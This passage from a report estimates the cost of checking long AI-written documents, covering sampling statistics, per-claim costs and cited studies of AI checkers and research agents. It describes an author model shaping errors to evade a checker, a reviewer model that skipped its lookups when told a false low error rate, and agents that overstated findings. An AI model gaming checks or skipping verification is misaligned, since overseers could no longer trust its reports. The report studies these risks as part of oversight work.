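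Cho and Sun instead had experts judge a sample of the answers that passed, and allowed a cut-off score only if a statistical test showed that its error rate was below 5%. As the experts judged more answers, the share that the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

When the user fixes one cut-off beforehand, an expert who checks a random sample of 59 passing answers and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. If 5% of passing answers were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors less than 5% of the time, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is 0.048. With one error, she needs a sample of 93 for the same confidence. Cho and Sun also prove that further AI verdicts can't replace the expert's judgments in general, since a record of which answers a verifier passed doesn't show whether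 it was right to pass them.

### Errors shaped to pass

The tests in this and earlier sections mostly use errors that a model made by accident or that testers planted. They don't cover an author that shapes its errors to get past the checker. A detection rate is an average over the errors in the test, so it may not hold for such an author. A checker that catches 80% of accidental errors could catch none from an author that makes only the kinds it misses.

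A panel of judges may not solve this, since judges that share a blind spot would all miss an error that falls in it. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the panel can become less reliable even as its measured correlation falls.

An author can get an error past the judge without intending to. When a model rewrites a sentence until the judge accepts it, the rewrite may fix the error or only remove whatever made it visible, and the sentence passes either way. Cho and Sun show that allowing more attempts can't reduce the number of answers that pass, but can raise or lower the share of them that are wrong.

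Lookups and recalculation still work against such an author, and so does an expert's random sample, since the author can't know which sentences she will pick. But a sample of 59 from the heat pump report's 300 factual sentences has only about a one in five chance of including any particular sentence. If the council's decision depends on one figure, such as the saving per flat, a person should always check it.

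## Whether the cost of checking stays flat as documents grow

One person can check the figure that a decision depends on, however long the report is. Checking everything else is harder. If the heat pump report grows from 60 pages to 600, software has ten times as many claims to examine, and the reader may have ten times as many flags to resolve. A checking cost is flat if it doesn't grow when the document gets longer. The argument that software can make it flat needs four premises:

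1. Every serious error shows up in some unit that a checker can examine by itself, such as a claim, a reference or a number.
2. The machine cost of checking one unit is small, and it stays the same in a longer document.
3. Nobody has to check the machine's verdicts again.
4. The work left for people doesn't grow with the document.

If all four are true, a council officer will spend as long checking the 600-page report as the 60-page one, and only the computing cost, which is small, will grow.

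### Errors that a single claim reveals

The premise about units holds best for facts copied from a source. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check one-page briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' filings. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a filing at a time. With nine lookups, enough to check every line, it caught all 25 planted errors. With three lookups it caught 12, and with one it caught 8.

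Lijo put each error in a single figure, so the test couldn't include errors that no single figure reveals, such as the missing installation cost in the heat pump report or the savings measured only on volunteers. A checklist can turn such an error into a unit to check, for example by asking "Does the report state the installation cost?", but somebody has to think of the question first.

### The machine's share of the cost

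The machine cost of checking each sentence stays mostly flat as documents grow. DeepFact-Eval's thorough check costs $1.16 per sentence and a support check costs about one cent, and neither price depends much on the document's length.

The cost of checking each sentence depends a little on the document's length. DeepFact-Eval starts by reading the whole report for context. A 60-page report has roughly 40,000 tokens, so reading it costs about 8 cents at the GPT-4.1 price that Huang and colleagues used. If the agent reread a 600-page report for every sentence, each reading would cost 80 cents and the total cost per sentence would rise from $1.16 to almost $1.90. A checker can avoid this by saving its notes on the context or fetching only what it needs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes Sauron, a checker that requests only the evidence each criterion requires. With GPT-5.6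 Sol, it read fewer than half as many tokens as its strongest rival, cost 23% less and was more accurate.

Checking for contradictions is the clear exception, because ten times as many claims form about a hundred times as many pairs. Comparing every pair among 3,000 claims would cost about $45,000 at one cent per pair. Reading the claims into a table once avoids most of this cost.

A machine check can also take the reader little effort and still cost far more than writing the text. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write false news articles and used an agent with web search to check them. Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast.

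Almost all of that range comes from the price of writing, which varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. Web searches accounted for 11.46 of the 17.86 cents, or nearly two-thirds, so cheaper checking models would close only part of the gap. Even if the checking model were free, the searches would cost almost eight times as much as the writing.

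These ratios don't transfer directly to honest reports. The researchers measured the writing costs but estimated the checking costs from the agent's searches and transcript length. The articles were also deliberately false, and an honest report with good references takes fewer searches to check. A deep research report also costs more to write than a news article, because the agent does its own searching. But a thorough check costs more too. If the heat pump report cost $5 to write, the $348 check of its 300 sentences would cost about 70 times as much. Checking will probably keep costing more than writing, but how much more depends on how thorough the check is and how much the writing costs.

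### Verdicts that nobody checks again

A formal proof needs no further checking once a proof assistant has accepted it. Reference checks can need almost as little follow-up, since the best two-stage checker wrongly flagged only 4% to 6% of sound references in its developers' tests.

The best evidence for prose comes from Cho and Sun, who used experts' judgments to build a rule that released 24.2% of a system's answers without review. The experts judge a sample once, before the system goes into use, so their work doesn't grow with the number of later answers.

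But people still had to check the other three-quarters of the answers. If the same share held for the heat pump report, the reader would have to check about 227 of the 300 claims herself, and 2,270 in a report ten times as long. Cho and Sun's guarantee also assumes that the writing model and the verifier stay the same after the experts have judged the sample, so a company that switches to a newer model has to pay the experts to judge a new sample.

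A document may also pass because the automated reviewer checked very little of it. Lijo's reviewer decided how many figures to look up, with instructions to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one test, 30% of the draft briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this rate, it looked up figures in all 40 drafts and missed no errors. When Lijo gave it a false rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and 9 briefs went out with a wrong figure.

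Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the writer's track record as unverified, but that didn't fix the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment covers one model that was following the costs in its prompt, so other checkers may behave differently. Even so, whoever sets up a checker can easily leave out the writer's track record and use ordinary software to reject any pass without a recorded lookup.

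### How long people take to check

Few researchers have timed people checking long AI-written work outside code. The broadest figures come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's set of office tasks from 44 occupations. According to Lijo, an expert needs 404 minutes to do one of the 220 public tasks and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Experts spent those 109 minutes grading work for the benchmark, and they might take longer over work they had to sign.

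Review therefore takes 27% as long as doing the task. An expert who reviews every output can work at most 3.7 times as fast, even if the AI finishes instantly and never makes a mistake. With GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes per task, the limit is 3.6 times. The real gain was probably much smaller, because experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's only 39% of the time. If they had to redo the other 61% from scratch, they would work only 1.12 times as fast. If review still took 27% as long, an analyst who needs three weeks to write a report would need about four days to review an AI's version.

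Three smaller studies give mixed results. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) timed six damage assessments of medical devices, three with an AI writing system and three without. The system halved the writing time and cut the research time by a third, but the final review took twice as long. Total time still fell by 30%.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted patient reports and rated them about as good as their own. Their review time didn't fall, because they were responsible for the reports and had to check everything. For *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 authors produced a climate assessment with an AI assistant. They logged 46 hours and 33 minutes over 104 versions, or about three and a half hours each. That time includes writing as well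 as checking, but not any proofreading outside the tool.

These figures are averages or single cases, so they don't show how review time changes as a document gets longer. The records behind DeepFact are more useful because they count claims. Huang and colleagues report more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all four rounds. About two-thirds of that time went into the first round, when the specialists worked alone and spent roughly 17 minutes per claim. In the second round they reviewed only the claims that still needed a person, with evidence from an agent, and spent about 9 minutes on each. In the last two rounds this fell to about 5 minutes. These estimates are rough because the researchers published the split between rounds only for the test set. Familiarity with the reports explains part of the drop in time per claim.

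A fixed number of minutes per claim is a simplification. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that nobody can infer checking time from the length of a text, because it depends on how new the material is, what evidence exists, how much the reader knows and what is at stake. Huang and colleagues found that one hard claim could take hours, and that annotators concentrated on the first several claims and then did worse as a session went on. A specialist checking a report from a neighbouring branch of the same field also worked more slowly and made more mistakes. Longer reports usually cover more subjects, so the time per claim probably rises with length.

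Lijo uses a model from search theory to work out how long a sensible reader should check a draft. Suppose a draft contains a serious error with probability *q*. If the error is there, the reader needs *κ* minutes on average to find it. Repairing it costs *R* minutes, and letting it through costs *c* minutes later. The best checking time is then

*κ* × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

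If *q* is below *q*†, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%. With these values, a reader should spend about 12 minutes checking a draft that has a 10% chance of a serious error.

Suppose the document is ten times as long, so that an error takes ten times as long to find and the chance that there is one rises from 10% to 65%. The best checking time becomes about 100 minutes, roughly eight times as much. Even with this extra time, the probability *q*† that a careful reader lets an error through rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The model allows for only one serious error per draft, so these numbers are illustrations, but they suggest that checking takes more time and misses more errors as documents grow.

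When checking takes too long, people may skip it. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be hard for the AI of the time. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got the right answer. Saving 11.5 minutes was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

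*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. The gap widens until firms find it profitable to use unchecked work, although everyone else bears part of the risk. The argument is theoretical, and a cheaper way of checking would weaken it. But it explains why a linear cost matters, since a reader with a fixed number of hours can check only so many pages, however many the machine writes.

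### The cost for 300 claims and for 3,000

The total cost of checking a document with *n* claims is roughly

*n* × *m* + *n* × *f* × *h* + *n* × *u* × *r*

Here *m* is the machine cost per claim, *f* is the share of claims that the checker flags, and *h* is the human cost of resolving a flag. The checker can't decide a share *u* of the claims, and *r* is the human cost of settling each of these.

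The table applies the formula to the heat pump report, counting each of the 300 factual sentences as one claim. At the rates measured for DeepFact-Eval, the checker would flag 55 of the 300. Other checks would flag more, so a quarter is a reasonable round figure. Ten minutes per flag is close to the 9 minutes DeepFact's specialists needed when they first reviewed an agent's evidence. The 5% and 30 minutes for undecided claims are guesses.

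| Part of the cost | Assumption | 300 claims | 3,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine checks | $1.16 per claim | $348 | $3,480 |
| Resolving flags | 25% of claims, 10 minutes each | 12.5 hours | 125 hours |
| Settling undecided claims | 5% of claims, 30 minutes each | 7.5 hours | 75 hours |
| Total human time | | 20 hours | 200 hours |

If the reader's time costs $60 an hour, her 20 hours cost $1,200, more than three times the machine bill. Resolving flags accounts for $750 of that, the largest share. The long report takes her 200 hours, or five working weeks. If writing the long report would also take ten times as long, checking either report takes a sixth of the time she would need to write it. Delegation therefore still saves time, but the cost of checking rises with length.

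If the machine checks became free, the total cost would fall by only 22% at either length. It would be better to spend the savings on a stronger checker. Each percentage-point drop in the share of claims flagged saves six seconds per claim, worth 10 cents. A checker that flagged 10% of claims instead of 25%, and caught as many errors, would be worth up to $1.50 more per claim.

A checker that catches every error has to flag at least the share of claims that are wrong. If 30 of a document's 300 claims are wrong, even a perfect checker flags 30, which take five hours to resolve. Settling these claims would then take up most of the reader's time, and a cheaper model doesn't shorten the work when a claim needs a phone call or a new survey. A perfect checker would flag fewer claims only if the writer made fewer errors.

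The formula also leaves out the errors the checker misses. DeepFact-Eval would miss about 7 of the 30 errors, and about 72 of 300 in the long report. If each missed error took 10 hours to fix later, as in Lijo's example, the 7 would take 70 hours, more than three times as long as all the checking. A slower, more careful check could then take less time overall.

### Checking a random sample

Random sampling is the only method whose checking time doesn't grow with the document. If 59 randomly chosen claims all turn out to be sound, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, whether the document has 300 claims or 3,000. Checking 59 claims takes about 17 hours at 17 minutes each. This saves only about 3 hours on the 300-claim report, but more than 180 on the 3,000-claim one.

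A stricter standard needs a larger sample. The rule of thumb is 3 divided by the error rate.

| Error rate to rule out | Sound claims needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers are for very long reports, and short ones need somewhat fewer. They also hold only if the reader never misses an error. DeepFact's specialists, working alone, caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. If the reader catches 60% of errors, finding none in 59 claims rules out only error rates of about 8% or more, and she would have to find none in 99 claims to rule out 5%.

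Sampling measures the error rate, but the reader may care more about whether the report contains a single fatal error. A sample of 59 claims would include that error only about one time in five in a short report of 300 claims, and one time in fifty in a long report of 3,000. For a 95% chance of catching it, the reader would have to check 285 claims in the short report or 2,850 in the long one. A sample with no errors also leaves room for more undetected errors in the long report, almost 150 compared with almost 15 in the short one.

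A good report can also fail a sample check. If only 1% of its claims are wrong, a random sample of 59 will include at least one error 45% of the time. The reader then has to enlarge the sample, send the report back or check all of it, and a full check takes more work as the report gets longer.

Sampling is cheapest for someone who commissions many similar documents, because she can test the writer instead of each text. Lijo's drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which suggests that fewer than about 2.1% of its briefs would contain one. That is well below the 4.5% at which a full check paid for itself, and Lijo concludes that the reviews could have stopped. Having Haiku draft and a second model review cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone. But in Lijo's other example, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate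 of 0.85%, and the same calculation requires 352 clean drafts to show a rate that low. A council that orders one heat pump report every few years will never have that many, and a record built on short financial briefs wouldn't apply to its report.

### Work in which the agent makes more of the decisions

A long document doesn't necessarily require much autonomy to write. An agent filling in a 600-page inventory of heating systems from a fixed template decides very little, whereas a ten-page research paper may depend on dozens of decisions about which data to use, which ideas to drop and when to stop. Every claim in the paper may be correct even if those decisions were wrong.

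Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers, after months of work on the questions, then graded the agent's results the way conference reviewers would.

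The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a fault in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways to detect when a model's data has changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of such a change existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". In the other paper, the author found that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied.

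A claim-by-claim check would have found little wrong. The researchers found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. By the formula above, a person would need a little over three hours to check a paper with 50 claims. The researchers' review took days and required experts on the exact question, because the reviewers had to judge whether the experiments could answer it.

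AI reviewers found many of the same faults, but their comments mixed fatal problems with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned "Weak Reject", which was more lenient than Kirgis and colleagues were, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues also note that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

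Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers were also already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but both models now have stronger successors. The result is best read as evidence about what checking requires. A better agent would produce more papers worth accepting, but someone would still have to judge whether they answer the question.

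Checking autonomous work also means reading more than the final document. A rival checker that saw only the agent's final answer never scored above 0.70 in the tests of Sauron, whichever of eight models it used, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false verdicts and misses. Sauron also read the log of the agent's actions and inspected the files and data the agent left behind, and it scored about 0.95 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the benchmark supplied the criteria, whereas a reader of open-ended work has to decide what to look for. The log also grows the longer the agent works, even if the final document stays at ten pages.

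Many failures start early. Rasheed and colleagues cite an analysis of systems with several agents in which 44% of failures came from unclear instructions, misread tasks or a poor division of the work, and such mistakes carry through everything the agents do afterwards. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A researcher who read the log at the end of the first day could have sent the agent back to its other ideas with five days left. Nobody has tested whether this would have rescued either paper, but it would probably have taken less of an expert's time than reviewing the finished one. The more decisions an agent makes alone, the more of these interventions it would need, so the time spent on them would grow even if the document stayed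 the same length.
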